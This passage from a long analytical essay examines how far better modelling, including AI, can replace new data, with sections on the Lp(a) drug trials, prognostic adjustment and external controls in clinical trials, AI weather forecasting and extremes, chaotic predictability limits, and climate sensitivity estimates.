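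If lepodisiran works in both groups, the likely explanation is that pelacarsen was too weak or had a harmful effect of its own. If it works only in people without existing disease, the best explanation is that pelacarsen was given too late. If it fails in both groups, and olpasiran fails too, nobody will know whether Lp(a) is harmless or whether 55 is already too late to start treatment. Testing the drugs on much younger people would settle that, but if one in a thousand has an event each year, reaching 844 events would take about 94,000 people and ten years.

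Genetic studies like these can't answer this question either, however large they become, because they compare people whose Lp(a) was high all their lives with people whose Lp(a) was low all their lives. They include hardly anybody whose level fell steeply in late middle age. A better reasoner with the same records could have noticed this identification problem and been less confident, but it could hardly have known that the answer would be no.

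### Whether one failure discredits genetic evidence

The health news site STAT drew a much broader lesson, advising readers to mention such failures the next time somebody says that AI will cure every disease (quoted in Schwitzer, 2026, *What we can learn from "slam dunk" trials that failed*). STAT pointed out that genetics was supposed to improve the odds of success. Results presented at the same meeting showed that a second drug had also failed, though genetic studies had supported its target, the inflammatory protein IL-6.

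Two failures in one weekend are a poor sample. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues compared thousands of drug programmes and found that those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from early trials to approval. Many of those would still fail. If one programme in ten normally succeeds, for instance, about one in four would succeed with genetic support. A developer could then expect as many successes from ten genetically supported programmes as from 26 ordinary ones. Genetic support therefore saves experiments, though it does not make any particular trial unnecessary.

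### Whether better drugs would make trials short

Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that AI could speed them up by designing better drugs. By the formula, a trial of a drug that halves the event rate needs 88 events, about a tenth as many as a trial of a drug that prevents a fifth of events. Some real drugs are this effective. Daraxonrasib, a new drug for pancreatic cancer, nearly doubled patients' survival time, according to CNN. If the death rate is constant, doubling survival time means halving the death rate. About 88 deaths would then be enough to detect the benefit, and in pancreatic cancer they occur quickly.

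But pelacarsen was already powerful by the measure its designers had. It removed more than three quarters of the Lp(a), and patients did not benefit. A more intelligent designer might have made a drug that removed all of it, but that drug would have faced the same trial, probably with the same result. Amodei's argument depends on choosing targets that matter to patients, and the evidence about which targets matter comes partly from trials like this one.

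A drug's effect is also limited by how much of the disease its target causes. If Lp(a) caused a fifth of the events in these patients, a perfect drug against it would have a hazard ratio of 0.8, and a trial would still need 844 events to detect the benefit. Heart disease has many causes, and these patients were already receiving good treatment for several of them. AI might get round this limit by combining drugs, or by finding patients whose disease has a single dominant cause, as some cancers do. The argument is therefore stronger for those cancers than for heart disease.

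Developers who aimed only at very large effects could also abandon failures sooner. Lp(a)HORIZON's patients would have had 88 events within about five months. If the results had shown no difference at that point, the confidence interval would have run from 0.66 to 1.52, narrow enough to rule out a halving of the risk but not the 15 per cent reduction that evolocumab achieved. Heart attacks are so common that a drug of that strength can prevent a great many of them, and developers who ran only short trials would miss it.

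Even when a drug works very well, researchers need just as much data to find its rare harms. If it causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, they must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. If a harm takes five years to appear, they can't observe it sooner. Regulators sometimes accept this uncertainty for a drug that treats a fatal cancer, but they have less reason to accept it for an injection that a billion fairly healthy people might take for decades.

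## Simulated control patients in clinical trials

About half of the 8,350 patients in Lp(a)HORIZON received a placebo. Doctors already had records on many thousands of similar patients who had never taken pelacarsen, and a trial that made use of such records might not need to enrol so many people. Researchers have three main ways of doing this:

- In prognostic adjustment, they use old records to predict how each trial patient would do without the new drug, and allow for the predictions when they compare the groups. Companies often sell this as a "digital twin" of the patient.
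- In an externally controlled trial, patients from outside the trial stand in for some or all of the placebo group.
- In an in silico trial, researchers simulate the patients, often with a model of how the body works.

### Adjusting for predicted outcomes

Suppose that a trial measures how far each patient's memory declines. Let *Y* be the decline and *S* the decline that a model predicted from data collected before treatment. The correlation between them within each group is ρ. An analyst subtracts *b* times the prediction from each outcome, which leaves a variance of

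Var(*Y* − *bS*) = σ*Y*² − 2*b*ρσ*Y*σ*S* + *b*²σ*S*²

This is smallest when *b* = ρσ*Y*/σ*S*, and it is then

(1 − ρ²)σ*Y*²

The variance of the estimated treatment effect is proportional to this quantity divided by the number of patients. The number of patients needed for a given precision is therefore multiplied by 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Patients needed instead of 1,000 | Effective sample size multiplied by |
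|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 910 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 510 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 190 | 5.3 |

Because the correlation is squared, moderately good predictions save few patients. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25 per cent.

The saving in patients is limited partly by how much the recorded traits can explain and partly by how well the model uses them. *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials* (Siegfried, 2021) gives the number of patients needed as (1 − *R*²ρ²)*n*, where *R*² is the share of the variance that the recorded traits can explain and ρ is now the correlation between the model's score and the best possible score. If the traits can explain half the variance and ρ is 0.8, the saving is 0.5 × 0.64, or 32 per cent. A more intelligent modeller could raise that to 50 per cent, but going further would require measuring something new about the patients.

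Heart attacks are a particularly hard case. Suppose a model correctly divides patients with an average risk of 12 per cent into a low-risk half, at 6 per cent, and a high-risk half, at 18 per cent. This prediction explains only about 3 per cent of the variance in outcomes, because most people in both halves stay well. It would only slightly reduce the number of patients needed for a trial like Lp(a)HORIZON.

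### Why poor predictions do not bias a randomised trial

The adjusted estimate of a drug's effect is

(*Ȳ*₁ − *Ȳ*₀) − *b*(*S̄*₁ − *S̄*₀)

where the bars mean averages, 1 marks the treated group and 0 the control group. For example, suppose that memory declines by 4.0 points in the treated group and 5.0 in the control group, so the drug seems to prevent one point of decline. But the model had predicted 4.8 points for the treated patients and 5.2 for the others, because the treated group happened to be slightly healthier at the start. With *b* equal to 1, the adjusted benefit is 0.6 points.

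The predictions use only data from before the treatment began, and a coin toss decided who got the drug. The two groups' average predictions can therefore differ only by chance, and over many repetitions of the trial the difference would average zero. This is true however bad the model is. If it predicts 10 points too much decline for everybody, the error cancels. If its predictions are random numbers, *b* comes out close to zero and the adjustment does almost nothing. A bad model wastes the chance to save patients, but it does not make a useless drug look effective. (Estimating *b* from the same data can introduce a slight bias in small trials.)

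The European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted this reasoning in its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022). PROCOVA is a commercial version of the method, and the agency considers it acceptable for the main analysis of mid-stage and late-stage trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale. Companies may also use it to enrol fewer patients, if they allow for uncertainty in the predictions and keep the trial large enough for its other purposes. EMA declined to judge how accurate such models are or whether they would meaningfully reduce the number of patients needed. It warned that predictions based on old records may be poor once the available treatments change.

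It also pointed out that the reduction in patients depends on what analysts would have done otherwise. Many trials already adjust for a simple measurement such as each patient's starting score. If a trial would need 1,000 patients with no adjustment, adjusting for a starting score that has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome lowers the number to 750, and adjusting for a digital twin with a correlation of 0.6 lowers it to 640. The twin therefore reduces the number by 36 per cent compared with no adjustment, but by only 15 per cent compared with using the starting score.

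### The savings measured so far

The results from real patients are modest. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (Jingyuan Yang, 2026) describes a reanalysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial, in which adjusting for a digital twin lowered the unexplained variance by about 9 to 15 per cent, depending on the outcome. That corresponds to correlations of only 0.30 to 0.39. With this reduction, a trial could have enrolled 9 to 15 per cent fewer patients, or shrunk the control group alone by 17 to 26 per cent.

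But AWARE had already enrolled all its patients, so the method did not reduce the number enrolled. The same is true of the Alzheimer's trial that the developers of PROCOVA reanalysed for EMA. *A Weighted Prognostic Covariate Adjustment Method* (2023) cites a calculation that the method could cut a control group by 20 per cent, but the figure comes from a trial plan, not from results. Companies have been slow to adopt the method in Europe. Regulators at a meeting in May 2026 said they see few applications that use such combined scores, according to notes from EFSPI (2026), a federation of pharmaceutical statisticians.

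Better statistical methods may not increase a trial's power much. Schuler and colleagues proved in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* (2020) that with enough historical data, no other valid analysis has more power than prognostic adjustment, provided that the drug helps everyone equally and the past patients resemble the trial's control group. Under those conditions, further gains would have to come from richer measurements of patients, such as brain scans, that make their outcomes more predictable.

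### Prediction-powered inference

The same principle works outside medicine, wherever predictions are cheap and measurements are expensive. Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, consider a researcher who has *n* cases with real measurements and *N* more cases with only a model's predictions. To estimate an average, the researcher takes the average prediction and corrects it by the model's average error on the measured cases:

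estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ [*Yᵢ* − *f*(*Xᵢ*)]

where *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) is the prediction for an unmeasured case, and *Yᵢ* and *f*(*Xᵢ*) are the measurement and the prediction for a measured one. The correction removes the model's bias as long as the measured cases are a random sample of the same population. The variance is

Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*

compared with Var(*Y*)/*n* for the measurements alone.

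Suppose that half of all scans show a certain abnormality, and that an AI system misreads one scan in ten. The AI reads 10,000 scans, and the AI and doctors both read another 200. The formula gives a variance of 0.000525, compared with 0.00125 for the doctors' readings alone. Without the AI, doctors would have to read about 476 scans to get the same precision.

The method helps only if *N* is well above *n* and the predictions explain enough of the variance. In the scan example, the AI would have to misread fewer than a quarter of the scans for its predictions to help. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate that if only one scan in ten showed the abnormality, the error rate would have to be below about 9.5 per cent.

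A later version called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a weight estimated from the data, so that bad predictions count for little. With unlimited predictions and the ideal weight, the variance falls by the factor 1 − ρ², exactly as in a clinical trial. But estimating the weight uses up some of the information in the measurements. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that when the data follow a bell curve, one form of PPI++ beats the plain average only if the correlation exceeds about

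1 / √(*n*/2 − 2)

The correlation must be above 0.35 with 20 measurements and above 0.10 with 200. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that using predictions for only a well-chosen subset of cases can give a more precise answer than using them all.

### Past patients as a control group

An external control group can reduce the number of patients needed by far more, because a trial may then need no control group of its own. Researchers give everyone the drug, use outside records to predict how each person would have done without it, and average the differences between the actual and predicted outcomes. Errors in the predictions then no longer cancel. If the model predicts 2 points too much decline, the drug appears 2 points better than it is. Such errors can easily arise, because care improves over the years, clinics measure outcomes differently, and people who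 volunteer for trials are often healthier than other patients.

Adding more past patients does not remove the bias, and Jingyuan Yang notes that its size cannot be estimated from the trial's own data. This is another identification problem. A compromise is to randomise some patients to a small control group and add past patients to it, giving the past patients less weight if the two groups' outcomes differ. But with a small control group, only large differences are easy to detect. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 50 control patients has a standard error of 1.4, so a bias of 2 points could easily go unnoticed.

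The trials of AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, show how much can depend on the choice of controls. Huntington's is a fatal inherited brain disorder, and the treatment requires brain surgery. Some participants in the early trials had sham surgery instead, but according to HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years*, many of them could receive the real treatment after a year. For longer comparisons, the manufacturer used matched patients from Enroll-HD, a study that follows people with the disease.

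In September 2026, uniQure (2026), the manufacturer, reported on 12 patients four years after a high dose. Their scores on a combined measure of movement, thinking and daily function had fallen by 0.90 points, compared with 1.61 among the matched controls. That is 44 per cent slower decline, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (*p* = 0.144). When the company compared the same 12 patients with controls from an earlier version of the Enroll-HD data, the slowing was 54 per cent and statistically significant (*p* = 0.041).

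uniQure argues that the newer comparison understates the benefit. By four years 53 per cent of the control data was missing, and the people who had dropped out had been getting worse faster than those who stayed. This is a reasonable explanation, but the company ran the more favourable analysis after seeing the less favourable result. A better analyst could model who drops out and why, but could not recover measurements that nobody took.

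### The regulators' positions in 2026

The FDA has twice reversed its position on uniQure's gene therapy AMT-130. In 2024 it agreed that a comparison with patients outside the trial could be the main evidence for approval. In November 2025 uniQure disclosed that the agency no longer agreed, and the FDA then wanted a trial with sham surgery, according to BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls*. The agency reversed its position again in June 2026, after two of its leaders had left, as Bell (2026) reported in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that the FDA has now accepted the application for review. The company is preparing another trial of about 200 people, a third of whom will receive only standard care.

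The FDA's general position is more stable than this case suggests. According to RAPS's *FDA issues final guidance*, the agency typically reserves external controls for drugs whose effect is "large and self evident" or for diseases whose natural course is well understood. This makes sense statistically. If nearly everyone with a disease dies within a year and most treated patients are alive after five years, no plausible bias in the controls could explain the difference, whereas a small bias could explain the entire apparent benefit of a drug that slows decline by a fifth.

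The FDA is wary even of some control patients from the same trial. A platform trial tests several drugs against a shared control group, and some controls may have joined before a given drug was available. PharmTech's *FDA Updates Master Protocol* (2026) reports that draft FDA guidance from June advises leaving those patients out of the main comparison, because standard care may have changed in the meantime.

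European regulators take a similar view. EMA's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) calls randomised trials the gold standard and acknowledges that Europe has no specific guidance on external controls. The agency planned to discuss a draft in the last quarter of 2026. Participants in an EMA workshop in November 2025 broadly agreed that external controls can support a decision but cannot replace randomised evidence.

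The two agencies have so far issued principles rather than approvals for AI models and simulated patients. Under the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, the evidence a model needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on it and how much harm a mistake would do. The agencies published joint principles for AI in drug development in 2026, but Jingyuan Yang points out that neither document endorses any particular use of digital twins. Yang considers fully simulated trials most useful for planning, such as comparing entry rules or sample sizes before enrolling anyone.

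### Where simulation replaces human data

Simulation already replaces some tests on people when scientists understand the relevant process well. An MRI scanner can heat the wire that connects a pacemaker to the heart, and deliberately testing the worst cases in patients would be dangerous. Manufacturers instead calculate the heating in detailed digital bodies of different shapes and sizes, and check the method against measurements in tanks of gel. The method can be used for new devices because they obey the same laws of electricity and heat as old ones.

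Imaging is also fairly predictable. In VICTRE, published in 2018, FDA scientists simulated nearly 3,000 women having two kinds of breast X-ray. The newer, three-dimensional kind performed better in the simulation, as it had in an earlier study of real patients. As with the reanalysis of the nurses' records, the researchers already knew the result they hoped to match.

Drug companies use simulation most often to choose doses. In 2018 the FDA approved a 480-milligram dose of the cancer drug nivolumab every four weeks, as an alternative to 240 milligrams every two weeks, largely on the basis of modelling. The average concentration of such a drug in the blood is

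average concentration = dose / (clearance × time between doses)

where clearance is the rate at which the body removes the drug. Doubling both the dose and the interval leaves the average unchanged. The peaks are higher and the troughs lower, and a model fitted to blood samples from earlier patients can predict by how much. Trials at various doses had already shown that differences of this size had little effect on benefit or safety. The simulation therefore replaced a new trial of the schedule, but only because many people had already taken the drug.

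Some simulations replace animal tests rather than control patients. In 2008 the FDA accepted a type 1 diabetes simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua in place of animal testing for the software that controls automatic insulin pumps. Developers still had to test the pumps on people.

### Why untreated patients cannot reveal a new drug's effect

The average effect of a drug is

*E*[*Y*(1)] − *E*[*Y*(0)]

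where *Y*(1) is a patient's outcome with the drug, *Y*(0) is the same patient's outcome without it, and *E* means the average. Records of untreated patients contain only *Y*(0). They would be exactly the same whether a drug invented next year cures people, harms them or does nothing. By Bayes' rule they cannot change the odds between those possibilities, and the data-processing inequality means that no calculation on them can either.

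If a model could predict *Y*(0) perfectly, researchers could do without a control group and compare each treated patient with the prediction. If the drug helped everyone by the same amount, one treated patient would be enough to measure the effect. But if the benefit averaged 2 points and varied between patients with a standard deviation of 5, treating 100 people would still leave a standard error of 0.5. Even a model that identified every patient in Lp(a)HORIZON who would have a heart attack on placebo could not have shown that pelacarsen would make no difference.

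To predict *Y*(1), a patient's outcome on the drug, a model needs evidence about the drug itself, about similar drugs, or about how the drug's target causes disease. The genetic forecasts for Lp(a) were predictions of this kind, and they were wrong. When a drug is the first to act on its target, direct evidence of its effect on patients can come only from giving it to them.

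## Weather forecasting: AI trained on past weather

Weather forecasters usually find out within days whether a prediction was right, while a drug developer may wait seven years. Forecasters also have detailed records of the whole atmosphere going back decades. Since 2022, AI models trained on those records have overtaken physics-based forecasts on most standard measures.

In a physics-based forecast, a supercomputer starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations of air motion step by step. Better observations, models and computers have added about one day of useful forecast per decade, according to Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*. A three-day forecast is therefore about as good as a two-day forecast was ten years earlier.

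### An archive that already contains physics

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis dataset from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Like the archive behind AlphaFold, it existed before anyone used it to train these models. ERA5 gives temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point on a global grid. Instruments have never measured all of these everywhere at once, so ECMWF filled the gaps by running a physical weather model through past decades and repeatedly correcting it towards the observations.

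Meteorologists call this correction data assimilation. In the simplest case, with one quantity at one place, it is a weighted average:

estimate = model value + *K* × (observation − model value)

*K* = σ*m*² / (σ*m*² + σ*o*²)

where σ*m* and σ*o* are the typical errors of the model and the observation. Suppose that the model gives 14 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 11 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. *K* is then 0.8, and the estimate is 11.6 °C. Where there is no thermometer, the estimate depends on the model and on observations from nearby.

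ERA5 is partly measurement and partly simulation. In its strongest tropical cyclones, for example, wind and pressure balance each other as the equations of motion require. An AI model trained on ERA5 may contain no equations of motion, but it learns from data that those equations helped to produce.

### One step of a forecast

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, is a typical early model. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) describes how its small version works:

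1. The model receives two maps of the atmosphere six hours apart, such as midnight and 6 a.m.
2. It calculates a map for noon. At each point on a grid with one-degree spacing, this map gives six quantities at 13 levels of the atmosphere and five at the surface. That comes to about 5.4 million numbers.
3. The 6 a.m. and noon maps then go back into the model, which calculates 6 p.m. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast.

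During training, the developers compared the model's maps with the ERA5 maps for the same times and adjusted its 36.7 million parameters to reduce the error. The training data cover 1979 to 2015, or about 54,000 six-hour steps. Consecutive maps are very similar, so the effective sample size is smaller, but each map covers the whole planet and may show dozens of storms.

Messori and colleagues report that the full version of GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures. Its successor, GenCast, produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts showing different ways the weather could develop. GenCast beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. Once trained, AI models also run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

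### DeepMind's hurricane model

The largest recent gain is in forecasting tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a summary of a paper published in Nature in August, reports results for storms from 2023 and 2024. The company's model forecast the storms' paths, their strength and the extent of their winds three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. At the historical rate of improvement, that gain would have taken about a decade.

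The developers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The storm records probably matter a lot, because ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. The model's grid points are 28 kilometres apart, which meteorologists had thought too coarse for predicting a hurricane's strength. DeepMind says nobody fully understands why the model works so well.

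The model has also done well on storms that occurred after it was trained. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares it with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026. The model's errors in predicting a storm's position were smaller, by as much as 30 per cent at five days ahead. It predicted storm strength only about as well as the official forecasts, and a method that combines several models and corrects their biases did better than both.

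The comparison is slightly unfair to the human forecasters, who accept some loss of accuracy to keep their forecasts from swinging back and forth, because people use the forecasts to plan evacuations. DeepMind's early forecasts for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, jumped around far more than the official ones. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) also reports that the official forecasts draw on DeepMind's model, so the two sets of forecasts are not independent.

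In October the model correctly predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Three days ahead, it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). The main physics-based ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least a day too late. Isaias was the season's only Atlantic hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), so most of the evidence from 2026 comes from the Pacific.

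Better use of old data has therefore made forecasts more accurate, but every forecast still needs fresh data. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that most AI models start from a map that a physical model has assembled from the latest observations. A few newer systems work directly from the observations. Without observations from this week, even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of past weather could predict little more than what is normal for the time of year.

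### Storms stronger than any in the training data

An archive of about forty years does not include every kind of weather that is possible, and long-term warming makes some unprecedented events more likely. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how a model handles a storm stronger than any it was trained on. They used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that is fairly cheap to train, and prepared five sets of training data from ERA5:

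- the full data for 1979 to 2015
- the data without strong tropical cyclones, roughly categories 3 to 5 on the five-point hurricane scale, which meant removing a quarter of the maps
- the data with all the strong cyclones but a quarter fewer maps, chosen at random from the rest
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

Five models were trained on each set and tested on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, and in ERA5 the central pressure of these storms fell below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

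The models trained without strong cyclones failed to forecast them. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 kilometres per hour in one day in 2023, but all 255 of these models' forecasts showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering. Its forecast pressure stayed above 980 hPa. Forecasters relying on such a model would have expected a moderate category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong. The models also predicted weakening when they started from a storm stronger than any in their training data.

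The models trained with randomly chosen maps removed did about as well as those trained on everything, so the smaller dataset did not cause the failure. The usual scores did not show the failure either, because all these versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. The training data still included strong mid-latitude storms with equally low pressures, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour.

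Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong western Pacific storms correctly predicted that all the test storms there would intensify, and matched the fully trained models on three of the 13. The models trained without strong Atlantic storms did much better in the Atlantic than those trained without any strong cyclones. Learning from other regions may be why GraphCast could predict Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, since similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

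Sun's team expected other AI models to have the same weakness but tested only FourCastNet. Rare behaviour can be a problem for AI models even when a storm is not unusually strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, predicted typhoon paths better than physics-based models overall but did worse on the few that turned suddenly.

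A physics-based model has an advantage here because the equations of motion are the same for a category 5 storm as for a category 2. Sun and colleagues suggest using such models to simulate very strong storms and add the results to the training data, which is sensible because the equations contain knowledge that the archive lacks. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show another way to produce such storms. They made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022, until their weather model turned it west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. How much a forecasting model could learn from it depends on how realistic the weather model is under such conditions.

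### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested more types of weather and more models. They looked for places where temperature or wind in 2018 or 2020 broke the ERA5 record for that month, in data going back to 1979. For 2020 they counted 162,751 heat records, though one heatwave can break records at many grid points and times. GraphCast and two other AI models did better than HRES on most ordinary days, but HRES did better on the records. The AI models' errors also grew steadily with the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap.

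These results may reflect how the developers trained the models more than how well the models extrapolate. All three AI models give a single forecast, and this kind of training rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39 °C, so a model trained this way will not forecast a record, even though the chance of one is 50 per cent. If researchers then examine only the days when the record was broken, the forecast will be 3 °C too low every time.

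An ensemble avoids this problem because it can include both outcomes. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. About 40 per cent of the record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for DeepMind's WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble down to about the same level, so much of this shortfall was easy to fix. But three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's probabilities that a record would be broken still scored 24 per cent better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's scored 14 per cent better.

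Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also found that AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records, with mixed results for wind. The AI ensembles' advantage on heat grew for temperatures far beyond the old record, but mostly because they gave fewer false alarms. The data contained only 28 cases of such extreme heat, and on those WeatherNext 2 was 18 per cent less accurate than the physics-based ensemble.

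Van Velthoven's team also repeated Zhang's comparison for 2020. The AI models forecast record heat and cold more accurately than HRES when the team checked the forecasts against ERA5, but less accurately when it checked them against the maps from which ECMWF starts its own forecasts. HRES forecast the strength of record winds more accurately whichever dataset the team used. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal papers, not including these two new studies of ensembles, and also found that physics-based models tend to predict the intensity of extreme events better.

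The newer results make it look unlikely that AI models generally fail to extrapolate, but they do not contradict Sun's experiment. London broke records when it reached 40 °C in July 2022, but ERA5 contains thousands of hotter days in other places. A model trained on the whole world can apply what it learned in one region to another, as FourCastNet partly did with cyclones. Sun's team removed strong tropical cyclones in every region from the training data, which made the test much harder.

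Cyclone winds remain a weak point even for ensembles. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN, the DeepMind system behind WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based ensemble on 41 storms in 2025. FGN predicted storm positions better for about 90 per cent of them, but the peak winds on its weather maps were still too weak.

### Chaos and the two-week limit

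Even a perfect model would make mistakes, because nobody can measure the present atmosphere exactly and small errors grow. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed this in 1961, when he restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather with 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new forecast soon looked nothing like the old one.

If errors double every two days, an initial error *e*₀ grows after *t* days to

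*e*₀ × 2^(*t*/2)

and the forecast becomes useless when this reaches some limit *L*, after

*t* = 2 log₂(*L*/*e*₀) days

Suppose that forecasters start with a temperature error of half a degree, that the error doubles every two days, and that they consider a forecast useless once the error reaches 8 degrees. The forecast then lasts eight days. Halving the initial error to a quarter of a degree adds two days. A 30-day forecast would require an initial error of about 0.00024 degrees.

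For DeepMind's hurricane model, the same formula makes one extra day roughly equivalent to cutting the initial error by 29 per cent. If that error falls with the square root of the number of observations, as the standard error of an average does, the same gain would take twice as many observations. The real figure could be quite different, since faults in the models also cause errors in hurricane forecasts.

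Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements would eventually stop helping, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A thunderstorm can develop in an hour, while a large weather system takes days. Suppose that errors need five days to spread from features 1,000 kilometres wide to features twice that size. In a standard theory of turbulence, each halving of the size cuts the time to 63 per cent of what it was. Even if instruments could measure ever smaller features without limit, the total time would be only

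5 + 5 × 0.63 + 5 × 0.63² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

Meteorologists usually put the limit of useful weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) questions this figure with an experiment on GraphCast. The researchers ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and calculated how to change the starting maps to reduce the error. They repeated this until the changes stopped helping. GraphCast's forecasts from the improved starting maps stayed useful for up to 27.5 days, and some detectable skill remained at 33 days.

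Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the researchers needed the later weather to find the right starting maps. They could adjust millions of numbers in those maps, so some of the changes may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. To check this, they gave the same maps to Pangu-Weather. Its forecasts improved too, but considerably less, so part of the gain probably came from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere and part was specific to GraphCast.

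The result may also reflect something missing from the AI models. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that very small errors grow much too slowly in Pangu-Weather. If GraphCast has the same fault, its long forecasts are weak evidence of the limit in the real atmosphere, where errors the size of a thunderstorm spread quickly. The experiment gives reason to doubt the two-week limit but doesn't yet justify replacing it with a month.

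A more intelligent forecaster could fix the faults in the models and might infer a better starting map from the same observations. After that, longer forecasts would require better measurements, and if Lorenz was right, even those could not extend forecasts beyond about two weeks. His limit applies to the weather on a particular day, but slower changes can be predictable for longer. NOAA says it forecast the very strong El Niño of 2026, a warming of the tropical Pacific, months in advance.

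## Climate sensitivity: narrowing an estimate without waiting for warming

Scientists would have to wait centuries to directly check their estimates of how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) will eventually warm the planet. For more than forty years they have tried to narrow those estimates using theory, simulation and evidence about the past, and in 2020 they partly succeeded.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in the average surface temperature if the amount of CO₂ in the air doubles and then stays constant. The full rise takes centuries because the deep ocean warms slowly.

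### Why the range is wide and lopsided

The basic relation is

*S* = *F* / λ

where *S* is the sensitivity, *F* is the extra heating from doubled CO₂, and λ is the extra heat that the Earth sends into space for each degree of warming. The planet warms until the extra loss equals the extra heating. *F* is about 4 watts per square metre, and physicists know it to within about 10 per cent. λ is much harder to estimate because it depends on feedbacks, the changes that warming itself causes in water vapour, ice and clouds.

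In 1979 nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first well-known estimate. Their report, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, starts with a planet on which only the temperature changes. They put λ at about 4 for such a planet, which gives 1 °C of warming. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and this halves λ to about 2 and doubles the warming. Melting snow and ice also expose darker ground and water, which absorb more sunlight, so the group lowered λ to 1.7 and raised the warming to 2.4 °C.

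They thought λ could be wrong by 0.8 in either direction. If it is 2.5, *S* is 1.6 °C, and if it is 0.9, *S* is 4.4 °C. The same error in λ therefore lowers the best estimate of *S* by 0.8 °C or raises it by 2.0 °C. Errors in λ matter more when λ is small. Lowering it by 0.3 from 1.7 adds about half a degree of warming, while lowering it by 0.3 from 0.9 adds more than two degrees. This makes high sensitivities hard to rule out, even when scientists know the feedbacks fairly well.

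### Forty years at 1.5 to 4.5 degrees

The group based its final range mainly on five runs of early climate models, three from one laboratory and two from another. It judged that the first laboratory's models underestimated some feedbacks and the second's overestimated them, so it took 2 °C from the first as a lower bound and 3.5 °C from the second as an upper bound. It then lowered the bottom by half a degree and raised the top by one degree, mostly because of doubts about high clouds. The resulting range was 1.5 to 4.5 °C, with 3 °C the most probable value. The group called its bounds "at best informed guesses".

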